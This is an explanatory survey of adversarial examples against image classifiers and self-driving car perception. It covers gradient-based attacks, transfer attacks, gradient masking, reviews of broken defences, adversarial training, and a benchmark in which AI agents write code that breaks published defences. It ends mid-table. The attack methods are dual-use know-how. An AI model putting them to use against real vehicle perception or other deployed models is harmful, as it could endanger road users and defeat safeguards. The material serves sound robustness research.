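# Why machine learning is easier to attack than to defend, and what that means for self-driving cars

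## What adversarial examples are and how a car reads the road

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings a computer has tuned on many labelled examples. Given a picture of a panda, the network outputs the label "panda". If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the label becomes "gibbon", although a person still sees the same panda. Spam filters and virus scanners that use machine learning have the same weakness. The networks that find lanes, pedestrians and traffic signs for cars that steer and brake by camera have it too, and a wrong label there could cause a crash.

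In symbols, let *x* be the original input (for a picture, a long list of brightness values), *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *d* the change. Then *x* + *d* is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+d)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for the size of the change, which researchers most often measure as the largest change to any single value. Under this measure, a budget of 8 out of 255 lets the attacker make every pixel up to 8 brightness levels lighter or darker in each colour, on a scale from 0 to 255. Other measures add up the changes over the whole picture or count the pixels that differ.

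Some limit of this kind is necessary, and *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses a stop sign to explain why. If a vandal paints a yield symbol over the sign, a model that outputs "yield" has made no mistake. An attack on the model must leave the sign looking like a stop sign to people. The paper shows two photographs that look like the same ordinary stop sign, but a neural network classified one of them as a yield sign.

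### Following the gradient

Random changes to a picture rarely do any harm, but an attacker can find harmful ones with the mathematics used to train the network. During training, a computer calculates the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and its gradient, which shows how a small adjustment to each internal setting would raise or lower the loss. The engineer then adjusts the settings to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the settings alone and calculates the gradient for the picture instead, which shows whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would make the output worse.

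Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step method, which they named the fast gradient sign method. It shifts every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. The method is fast because it needs only one gradient calculation, but it does not look for the smallest change that would work. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that it was designed for speed.

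A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, ∇ its gradient and α the length of a step. "Sign" keeps only the direction for each pixel, plus or minus. Π moves any pixel that a step has carried past the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a single step of length ε from the original picture, the formula reduces to the fast method. The many-step version is called projected gradient descent, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

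Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that changes too small to see can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. They used a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If an attacker raises every pixel value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every one that has a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the score the same way. With *n* pixel values and weights of average size *m*, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*, so the same ε moves the score further in a larger picture.

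This example uses invented but plausible numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If each weight has a size of 0.01 and each value shifts by one brightness level out of 255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 5.9. In a logistic model, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, that multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than 350. Random noise of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.015, because its upward and downward pushes nearly cancel.

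Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. On a truly linear model, the one-step attack finds the exact worst change within the budget. Their logistic regression told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised that to 99% with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves the digits readable to a person.

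For a deep network there is no such guarantee. The loss rises and falls irregularly as the picture changes, so the attacker could get stuck on a minor peak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting the many-step attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The attack ended at many different pictures, but the final losses were all close together, with no extreme outliers, so an attacker who can calculate the gradient does not need a lucky starting point.

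### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

An attack's success rate, such as 90%, means little without a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, divides these assumptions into the attacker's knowledge of the system, ability to alter the data, and goal.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal settings, and can calculate the gradient directly. Makers don't normally release these settings, so white-box results show how bad an attack could be in the worst case. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the settings trains a substitute model for the same task, computes an adversarial example on it and uses that example against the real target. This works because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to have similar boundaries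 between labels, so an input that crosses a boundary in one model will often cross it in another. If the attacker can query the target, they can also use its outputs to label the substitute's training pictures, which makes the substitute more like the target.

One experiment by Mądry and colleagues shows the difference that knowledge makes. They took a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes and hardened it by adversarial training, which means training it on attacked pictures that the computer recalculates as the network learns. They then attacked it in several ways, each with a budget of 8 out of 255.

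| Attack | Pictures the network still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, 1 step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| Transfer, 7 steps, from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Transfer, 7 steps, from a copy trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

The ranking of the attacks matters more than the exact figures, which are from 2017 and don't measure how good defences are today. Attacks with more steps did more damage, and transfer attacks did less than the white-box attack with the same number of steps. How much less depended on the substitute. Pictures computed on an ordinary copy were almost harmless to this hardened network. A model claimed to "withstand attack" may therefore withstand only transfer attacks from a poor substitute.

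Capability covers what the attacker can alter. Much of the research uses invisible changes spread over the whole picture. Some definitions require the change to be small, including the one in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which defines an adversarial example as the result of a small perturbation to a natural example. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the change must be as small as possible. Someone who wants to get past a security system will change the input as much as they can and try to make the system's answer wrong by a wide margin.

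On a road, a patch is a more natural attack than an invisible change, because the attacker can normally alter only the objects in front of the camera, not the pixels inside it. A patch is a visible printed pattern confined to one area. The attacker searches for it using the same gradient but a different budget: pixels inside the area may take any value, and pixels outside it may not change. A patch can look like a sticker or graffiti, which a passer-by would notice and probably ignore. It also has to keep working after printing and from a range of distances and angles, which the formulas above do not require.

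The formula above works for an attacker who will accept any error, but an attacker may instead want a particular one. To get a chosen label, such as "yield" for a stop sign, the attacker calculates the loss for that label and changes the image in the direction that lowers it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the one-step version of this attack. A chosen error is generally harder to get, but it may be the only useful kind, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for a no-entry sign might well stop anyway.

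### How the problem came to light

Biggio and Roli date the first work of this kind to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a simple linear filter while leaving the message readable. Many people hoped that more complex models would be harder to fool. As late as 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the model's complexity was protecting it.

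Their attack, however, suited linear models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient of the nonlinear model itself and easily evaded PDF detectors. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, was first presented in 2013 and also described the substitute-model approach for an attacker who lacks the original. Šrndić and Laskov, who both co-wrote the paper, later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

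Christian Szegedy at Google found the same phenomenon while trying to see what image networks had learned. He looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. According to Biggio and Roli, he and his co-authors expected visible alterations to the object or its background, but the changes were almost imperceptible. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he dates the discovery to 2011 and says he did not publish it for almost two years because he was "too lazy". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) came out that December and presented it as one of two odd properties. Szegedy and his colleagues also found that the same altered picture often misled networks with a different design or different training data. The one-step method followed a year later, and from then on anyone with a trained network could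 produce adversarial examples in bulk.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

The experiments so far end when a model outputs a wrong label, but in a car, later stages use that label. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on automated vehicles, describes the usual design as a chain of perception, planning and control, in which each stage relies on the output of the one before.

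Suppose a car approaches a junction with a stop sign. Its camera captures a frame, and a neural network called a detector searches it for objects. For each object, the detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score, such as a small rectangle at the right-hand edge, "stop sign" and 0.94. Software usually discards boxes that score below some threshold.

The next frame arrives a fraction of a second later, and a tracker links the new boxes to the old ones, so the car's software treats them as one sign getting nearer. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm an object, and keep a confirmed object for a while if the detector misses it. A car travelling at a steady 50 kilometres an hour that can first detect the sign from 60 metres away reaches it in a little over four seconds. At 30 frames a second, the camera captures about 130 frames in that time, each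 from a slightly different distance and angle, and an attacker who causes an error in only one of them may change nothing.

Many cars then combine the camera's data with data from other sensors, in a step called sensor fusion. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works well in fog and rain. In early fusion, the software merges the raw or lightly processed data before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the results. For example, it projects the lidar detector's box around an object onto the camera image, and if that box overlaps enough with one from the camera's detector, it treats the two as one object. An attacker may then have to deceive more than one sensor, though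 each sensor has its own weaknesses. Fusion also gives limited protection for stop signs, because their colour and lettering come mainly from the camera.

Planning software takes the resulting list of objects, works out the car's own position from satellite signals, motion sensors and often a detailed map, predicts where other road users will go, and chooses a path and a speed. With a confirmed stop sign ahead, the plan is to halt at the line. Control software converts the plan into commands for steering, motor and brakes. (Some newer designs replace most of this chain with an end-to-end driving model, a single trained model that goes from sensor input to a planned path or a control command.)

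Two kinds of attack target this chain. In a hiding attack, the system fails to detect a real object. For example, the detector puts no box around a stop sign, and the car drives through the junction. In an appearing attack, the system detects an object that does not exist. For example, it classifies a pattern on a wall or a projected image as a stop sign, and the car brakes on an open road with traffic behind it. Misreading a stop sign as a yield sign falls between the two, because the system detects a real object but misclassifies it.

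How dangerous any of these is depends on whether a human is supposed to be watching the road. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the engineering body SAE's levels of automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (full). In driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2), the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a human must supervise it the whole time and step in when it goes wrong. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. The driverless taxis now working in several cities are Level 4. If a sticker hides a stop sign from a car with driver assistance, an attentive driver can still brake. A driverless taxi has to catch the error with its own sensors, maps and safety rules.

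### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether the attacker's advantage will last. An attacker needs to find only one change within the budget that works, while the defender has to rule out all such changes for every picture the model may meet. People who expect the advantage to persist point to the many defences that failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Others think better training is closing the gap. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach", and a year later Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot hoped that tools for verifying models would eventually give defenders the advantage.

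The other dispute is about whether the attacker's advantage applies to cars on the road. Much of the evidence concerns model-level success, in which an attack fools one perception model, but safety depends on system-level success, in which the attack changes what the whole car reports or does. Khan and colleagues warn that a perception error can cascade through planning into sudden braking or a collision, but list limited real-world testing among the gaps in the 48 studies they reviewed. In their stop-sign example, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot wrote that the altered image could make a car behave dangerously if the car lacked fail-safes such as a map of known stop signs.

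Resolving one dispute does not settle the other. Image models might stay easy to fool for decades while the cars that use them are hard to crash with a sticker. Much better models might also go into cars with fewer independent checks, where the few attacks that still worked would matter more.

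## The view that the attacker has a lasting advantage

The case for a lasting advantage starts from what each side has to achieve. In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that designing tricks that fool a model had so far been much easier than designing models that can't be fooled. Both had worked on defences, and they admitted that most proposed defences did not work very well.

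They gave two reasons. The first is that a defended model has to give a good output for every possible input. Ordinary models work well on only a tiny share of the inputs they could receive, which normally doesn't matter because the rest never turn up. An attacker can supply those other inputs, and needs only one that the model gets wrong.

The defender has to get a very large number of inputs right. The colour picture in the earlier example is 224 by 224 pixels and has 150,528 values. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, each value can stay where it is or move up or down by 1 to 8 levels, which makes 17 options. The attacker can choose among up to 17^150,528 pictures, a number with about 185,000 digits, and they all look much the same to a person. The defender needs the model to be right on every one of them, and on the equivalent set around every other photograph.

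Random testing does little to reveal rare failures that an attacker can find. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. Someone who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker can use the gradient to search for one directly. They call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

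The second reason is that nobody has a good theory of what the attacker's search will find. A linear model has a worst change that an engineer can calculate directly, but for a deep network mathematicians have no good tools for describing where the solutions to the search lie. That makes it very hard to argue that a defence rules out a whole set of adversarial examples. (Certified defences, which come with a proof, try to get round this.)

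Goodfellow and Papernot also compared machine learning with other contests between attackers and defenders. In cryptography, the defender seems to be ahead because, given reasonable assumptions such as a correct implementation, people can reliably send messages that an attacker can't decrypt. Privacy researchers have had similar success with differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation so that the result reveals very little about any one person, whatever the attacker knows or tries. In physical conflict, the attacker seems to be ahead, since it is much easier to build a nuclear bomb than a city that could withstand one.

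Goodfellow and Papernot did not know whether defence was theoretically hopeless or whether an optimal strategy might give the defender an advantage. They also warned against concluding from the no-free-lunch theorem that every model is equally vulnerable. According to the theorem, no learning algorithm beats any other on average over all possible datasets. But researchers who study adversarial examples assume that small changes to an input leave its correct label unchanged, and the theorem does not include that assumption. So Goodfellow and Papernot claimed only that the attacker had been ahead up to then. The stronger claim, that the attacker will stay ahead, rests mostly on what has happened to defences since.

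### Hiding the gradient

Many of those defences failed because they relied on taking away the gradient, which most attacks follow. Goodfellow and Papernot used a thought experiment to show why this doesn't work.

Suppose a model classifies a picture as "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". If the attacker changes the picture very slightly, the percentages also change very slightly, and the gradient shows which changes make "cat" more likely. If the defender then sets the model to output only its top label, the output stays "airplane" after a tiny change to the picture. The gradient is now zero, so it no longer shows the attacker which changes to make.

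Hiding a model's gradient doesn't change how the model classifies any picture. It still mistakes the same pictures for cats, and an attacker can find these errors with a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model whose gradient isn't hidden, computes adversarial examples on it and tries them on the defended model, which very often gets them wrong too. The defense doesn't affect this attack because the attacker never uses the defended model's gradient.

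This kind of failed defence is called gradient masking. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which also showed that the substitute attack works on models that reveal only their top label. They had three online services, run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, train models to recognise handwritten digits, then attacked the models from outside. MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples. Amazon's misclassified 96% and Google's 89%, after only 800 queries to each and with changes of up to 30% of the brightness range. The researchers also used the attack on a road-sign classifier trained on their own computer, and 64% to 69% of the altered signs fooled it. These models were simple by today's standards, and a limit of 30% allows large changes, but the attackers used neither the models' internal settings nor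 their training data.

Masking is often accidental. One defence of the time, defensive distillation, trained a second network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, which made the second network's responses smoother. Another was an early form of adversarial training that used only fast one-step attacks. Goodfellow and Papernot found that both defences flattened the model more than they corrected its errors. Attacks computed directly on the defended model failed, but examples computed on a different model often fooled it.

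This gives testers a way to detect gradient masking. An attacker who knows everything about a model should never do worse than one who has to use a substitute model, and a many-step attack should never do worse than a one-step attack. If the stronger attack does worse in either comparison, its gradients are probably misleading.

A substitute doesn't defeat every defence. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist many-step attacks still classified 86% of the attacker's pictures correctly when they had been computed on a copy without that training. Unlike masking, the training had changed which pictures the network got wrong.

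### The defender moves first

The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. Once a research group publishes a defence or a company ships a model, attackers can study it for as long as it stays the same. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model.

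Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows a great deal. They follow a principle from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They can do this because they keep one small thing secret, the key. According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, the owner of any such secret must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. The trained settings of a neural network therefore make a poor key. Replacing them means training again, and the new model will probably share many of the old one's weak spots, which is why transfer attacks work. An attacker who can query the model can also build a substitute without seeing the settings. Random choices that a model makes afresh for each picture are a legitimate secret, and several defences have relied on them.

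Because the attacker chooses last, the attacker can also choose a different method for each picture. Suppose a defender tests a model on 100 pictures, all of which it classifies correctly when nobody has altered them, and tries three attacks:

- Attack A fools the model on pictures 1 to 30.
- Attack B fools it on pictures 31 to 60.
- Attack C fools it on pictures 61 to 90.

Each attack on its own leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, and a paper that reports the three results separately will give that figure three times. But an attacker with all three methods can fool the model on 90 pictures, so the robust accuracy is really 10%. In symbols, let *c*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the model still gets picture *x* right under attack *a*, and 0 if it doesn't. The two figures come from taking the average and the minimum in a different order:

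$$\min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ c(a,x)=70\%\qquad\qquad \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ c(a,x)=10\%$$

This example is deliberately extreme. If the three attacks had fooled the model on the same 30 pictures, the combined figure would also be 70%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, who recommend the second calculation, note that in practice the single strongest attack often comes very close to the combined result. Someone may later find a fourth attack that lowers the figure further, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit.

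### The record of broken defences

Three groups of researchers, each including Nicholas Carlini, have re-examined batches of published defences to see how many would withstand a determined attacker.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods, from seven papers, that tried to detect and reject altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. They considered attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew its type but not its settings, and attackers who were fully informed. Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an unaware attacker. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

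One detector from that batch shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It was a network with an extra output label meaning "adversarial", and it caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored that label. When Carlini and Wagner took the label into account, their attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

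They described only one of the ten detectors as "not completely broken". It ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected a picture if the answers varied too much. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They then searched for changes that would fool many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of those attacks worked. On small colour photographs, the changes had to be about five times larger than before, but a person still couldn't see them.

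Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, leaving out any that came with a proof. Seven of the nine depended on gradient masking, and their attacks got past six of these completely and one partly. When a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, the researchers used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. When a defence relied on random choices, they averaged the gradient over many such choices. One random defence resized and padded each picture unpredictably. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but the averaging attack cut the defence's accuracy to zero.

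The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% robust accuracy, while the other defence had claimed much less.

After this, designers got better at testing. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), who give these figures in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, wanted to know whether the better testing had produced better defences. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported on every one, so they didn't report only the ones they broke. They got past all thirteen, and most added no robustness at all. When they contacted the designers, all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining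 team didn't reply.

The table gives some before-and-after figures. The first three rows are from the 2018 review and the other four are from the 2020 one. The budget in each case was about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Defence | Robust accuracy under the designers' attack | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recode the pixel values coarsely, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resize and pad the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
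| Clean up the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Hide random pixels and reconstruct the picture | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Have a hardened detector check each label | 30% | 11% |
| Let the hardened detectors choose the label | 55% | 37% |

The first defence showed a warning sign. Its designers' white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, but a transfer attack from another model left it with only 67%, which should not happen unless something is interfering with the white-box attack.

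The last two rows are more worrying, because the designers seemed to have done everything right. Their defence gave each label its own adversarially trained detector, which could reject a picture that didn't look like a real example of that label. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. But the designers had tested it with a flawed attack, which tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels at once. A real attacker needs to fool only one, so the test wasted much of its budget on the others and made the defence look stronger than it was.

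Other problems were more mundane. One team had written its own version of the many-step attack and left out the "sign" operation (deliberately, they said later), so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. When the model was confident, the gradient was tiny and the attack barely changed the input. Tramèr and colleagues needed only existing techniques for all thirteen defences, carefully fitted to each one.

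This record is very good evidence that you shouldn't trust a new defence just because its designers failed to break it, but it is weaker evidence that defence is impossible. The 2017 review covered only detectors, and the 2020 review deliberately picked ideas that differed from one another, so together they tested many clever additions but few variants of adversarial training, the approach that had survived in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues also said that some of the broken ideas might still have merit in another form. But adding an idea to adversarial training could also do harm. The pixel-hiding defence ended up at 32%, while adversarial training alone gave the same type of network more than 40%.

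### Attacks by AI agents

All of this took expert labour. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own attack. If that were still true, a shortage of experts would give defenders some protection.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could break defences. An agent here is a language model that can write and run programs, look at the results and try again. It receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of the pictures that stay within a set limit on how much each can change. The agent succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark has 24 defences that researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises and 51 in ordinary, often messy, research code.

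In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Their best agent on the real code broke 21% of the defences. By the version for the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching exercises. The newer models improved mainly on the real defences, which were harder. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of them and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, while the two models did about equally well on the exercises (79% and 75%).

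The other 63% may not be robust. In the March experiments, the best agent could run only 31 of the 51 real defences in the form an attack needs, and could calculate a gradient for only 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. These are programming problems that a patient human attacker could get past. Other errors overstate the agents' success. A defence that honestly claims a robust accuracy of 40% counts as broken under the halfway rule, even though nobody has refuted its claim. Some of the defences also had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper made little difference.

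The models in those tests date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have become much better programmers since, so the figure for current agents is probably at least 37%. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented new algorithms for attacking language models with no human involved. These algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Attacking suits this kind of automation because a program can check whether an attack works by running the altered pictures through the model and counting the errors. No program can run a similar check to show that a defence will hold against attacks nobody has tried. Still, designers can use the same agents to attack their own defences before publishing them, which should reduce the number of false claims.

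### Where the argument stands in 2026

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr (2026) give the most pessimistic recent account in *Position*. They call robustness to small, bounded changes a "toy" problem, because real attackers don't have to keep within 8 brightness levels, and say it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Yet the problem was about as convenient as researchers could hope for, since the attacker's goal was clear, the limit on changes was a single number, and automated attacks found worse cases than people did. They argue that if the field can't make progress on such carefully limited problems, there is little hope for messier ones.

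Rando and colleagues consider attacks on large language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, but somebody has to judge whether a language model's text is harmful, and there is no natural limit on what the attacker may type. The strongest attacks have often come from human experts, so defenders can't simply generate the worst cases and train on them. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, which also makes errors, and companies update their models without notice, so results are hard to reproduce. Some researchers reply that language models are easier to defend in one respect, because they only have to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier must get every label right. Rando and colleagues answer that the same harmful knowledge can appear in many forms, including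 the answers to a series of innocent-looking questions.

One broader objection to Rando and colleagues' pessimism is that the field looks stuck only because it has become more ambitious. On this view, researchers always knew that bounded changes were a stand-in for real attacks, and they have now moved on to studying real attacks. Rando and colleagues accept that studying real vulnerabilities is worthwhile, but they want researchers to state in each paper whether that is their aim or whether they are seeking scientific understanding, which Rando and colleagues think needs small, well-defined problems.

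Another objection is that a model doesn't have to be perfect, because a company can surround it with filters and other safeguards until failures are rare enough. People who think the attacker has a lasting advantage agree that this has protected users. But they worry that a complicated, secret system is hard for outsiders to test, so its weaknesses may stay hidden until someone exploits them.

Finally, some researchers say that progress is already being made, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average case but see barely any improvement in the worst case. They disagree partly about what counts as progress. If a defence cuts the share of pictures that an attacker can spoil from nearly all to a third, a carmaker benefits, particularly if other parts of the car catch some of the remaining errors. But an attacker who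 can choose the picture in advance and test it on a copy of the model will pick one from that third.

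## The view that better training is closing the gap

Adversarial training survived the 2018 review that broke most rival defenses, and people who think defenders are catching up point to how much it has improved. In 2017, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked pictures correctly classified 45.8% of the attacker's pictures. The best network now correctly classifies 75.28% on the same set of photographs in a tougher test, with the attacker still limited to changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels.

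### Training on attacked pictures

Engineers normally look for settings that make the loss small on the training pictures. In adversarial training, they look for settings that keep it small after an attacker has altered those pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as one problem inside another:

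$$\min_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's settings, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem of finding, for each picture, the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the engineer's problem of choosing the settings that minimize the average of those worst losses. Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with the many-step attack.

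In each training step of Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe, the computer takes a batch of one or two thousand pictures and records the network's outputs for them. It adds a small random change to each picture, then runs ten steps of the many-step attack within the budget of 8. Each attack step moves every pixel 2 brightness levels in the direction that pushes the output further from the recorded one. This produces a batch of adversarial examples.

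Next, the computer calculates a loss with two parts, one for wrong labels on the original pictures and one for differences between the outputs for the original and attacked versions. This two-part loss is a later refinement of the formula above that lets the engineer choose how to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. The computer adjusts the settings to reduce the loss and discards the adversarial examples. The adjusted network has slightly different weak spots, so the next batch needs new adversarial examples.

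Most of the computation goes into the attack. A forward pass runs a batch through the network to get its outputs, and a backward pass calculates gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes if it calculates gradients for the network's settings, but only about as much as one if it calculates them for just the pictures. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 1 + 2 = 3 forward passes' worth of computation. The adversarial step takes 1 to record the outputs, 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 for the attack, 2 to calculate the loss and 4 for the last backward pass, which has to handle both versions of every picture. The total is 27, nine times as much as an ordinary step.

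Engineers can avoid most of this computation by training with a one-step attack, but the network sometimes learns to resist only that attack. Its robust accuracy collapses while its clean accuracy stays high, which can make the problem easy to miss. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one network trained this way with a budget of 16 levels had a clean accuracy of 74.6% and a robust accuracy of zero.

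Researchers are getting better at preventing this. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that collapsed in about half of its runs until the researchers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, the set of photographs that most of this research uses. In their comparison, only a many-step method that needed several times as much computation did better.

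### More pictures and larger networks

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers train models on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000.

That is enough for ordinary training but not for adversarial training, because resistance to attack carries over poorly to new pictures. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) measured this on one of the leading robust networks. On unaltered pictures, the network got 99% of the training set and 93% of the test set right. Under attack, it still got 93% of the training set right but only 74% of the test set.

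More training pictures narrow this gap, and generative models can produce almost any number of them. Earlier teams had used up to 50 million synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their best network. They showed it 500 million samples in all, including repeats, with one real photograph for every seven synthetic pictures. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Another network, which they trained only on synthetic pictures, reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%, which would have been a record a few months earlier.

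Larger networks help too. Amini and colleagues report that plain adversarial training of ResNet-18, a small standard design, gives a robust accuracy of about 48% after six hours on a single processor. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71%. But a network's size has to be in proportion to its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million settings, trained on more pictures, beat the earlier record-holder with 267 million by about one percentage point.

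### A common test

These figures would mean little if each team had tested its network with its own attack, because flawed home-made attacks made many earlier defences look stronger than they were. Since 2020, most teams have used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the designer to adjust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists two versions of the many-step gradient attack with different loss functions, a third attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and a fourth that searches at random without using the gradient. A picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all four.

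This test is harsh, and nearly all ordinarily trained models in *Beyond Accuracy* fell below 10% accuracy under it. It is also harsher than earlier tests. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 51.3% accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack. The 45.8% from 2017 would therefore probably be lower under today's test, making the real improvement larger than it looks.

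RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank robust models. Its organisers also invite outsiders to try adaptive attacks, so that they can list the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. These outside attacks matter because AutoAttack misses some weaknesses. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that it tends to overrate defences that clean up the picture with a generative model before classifying it.

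The table shows how the best result on CIFAR-10 has changed, with a budget of 8 out of 255 throughout. The figures for 2020 to 2023 are leaderboard scores from *Auto-ART* (2026), a review that also presents a testing tool.

| Year | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% (20-step attack, before AutoAttack) |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
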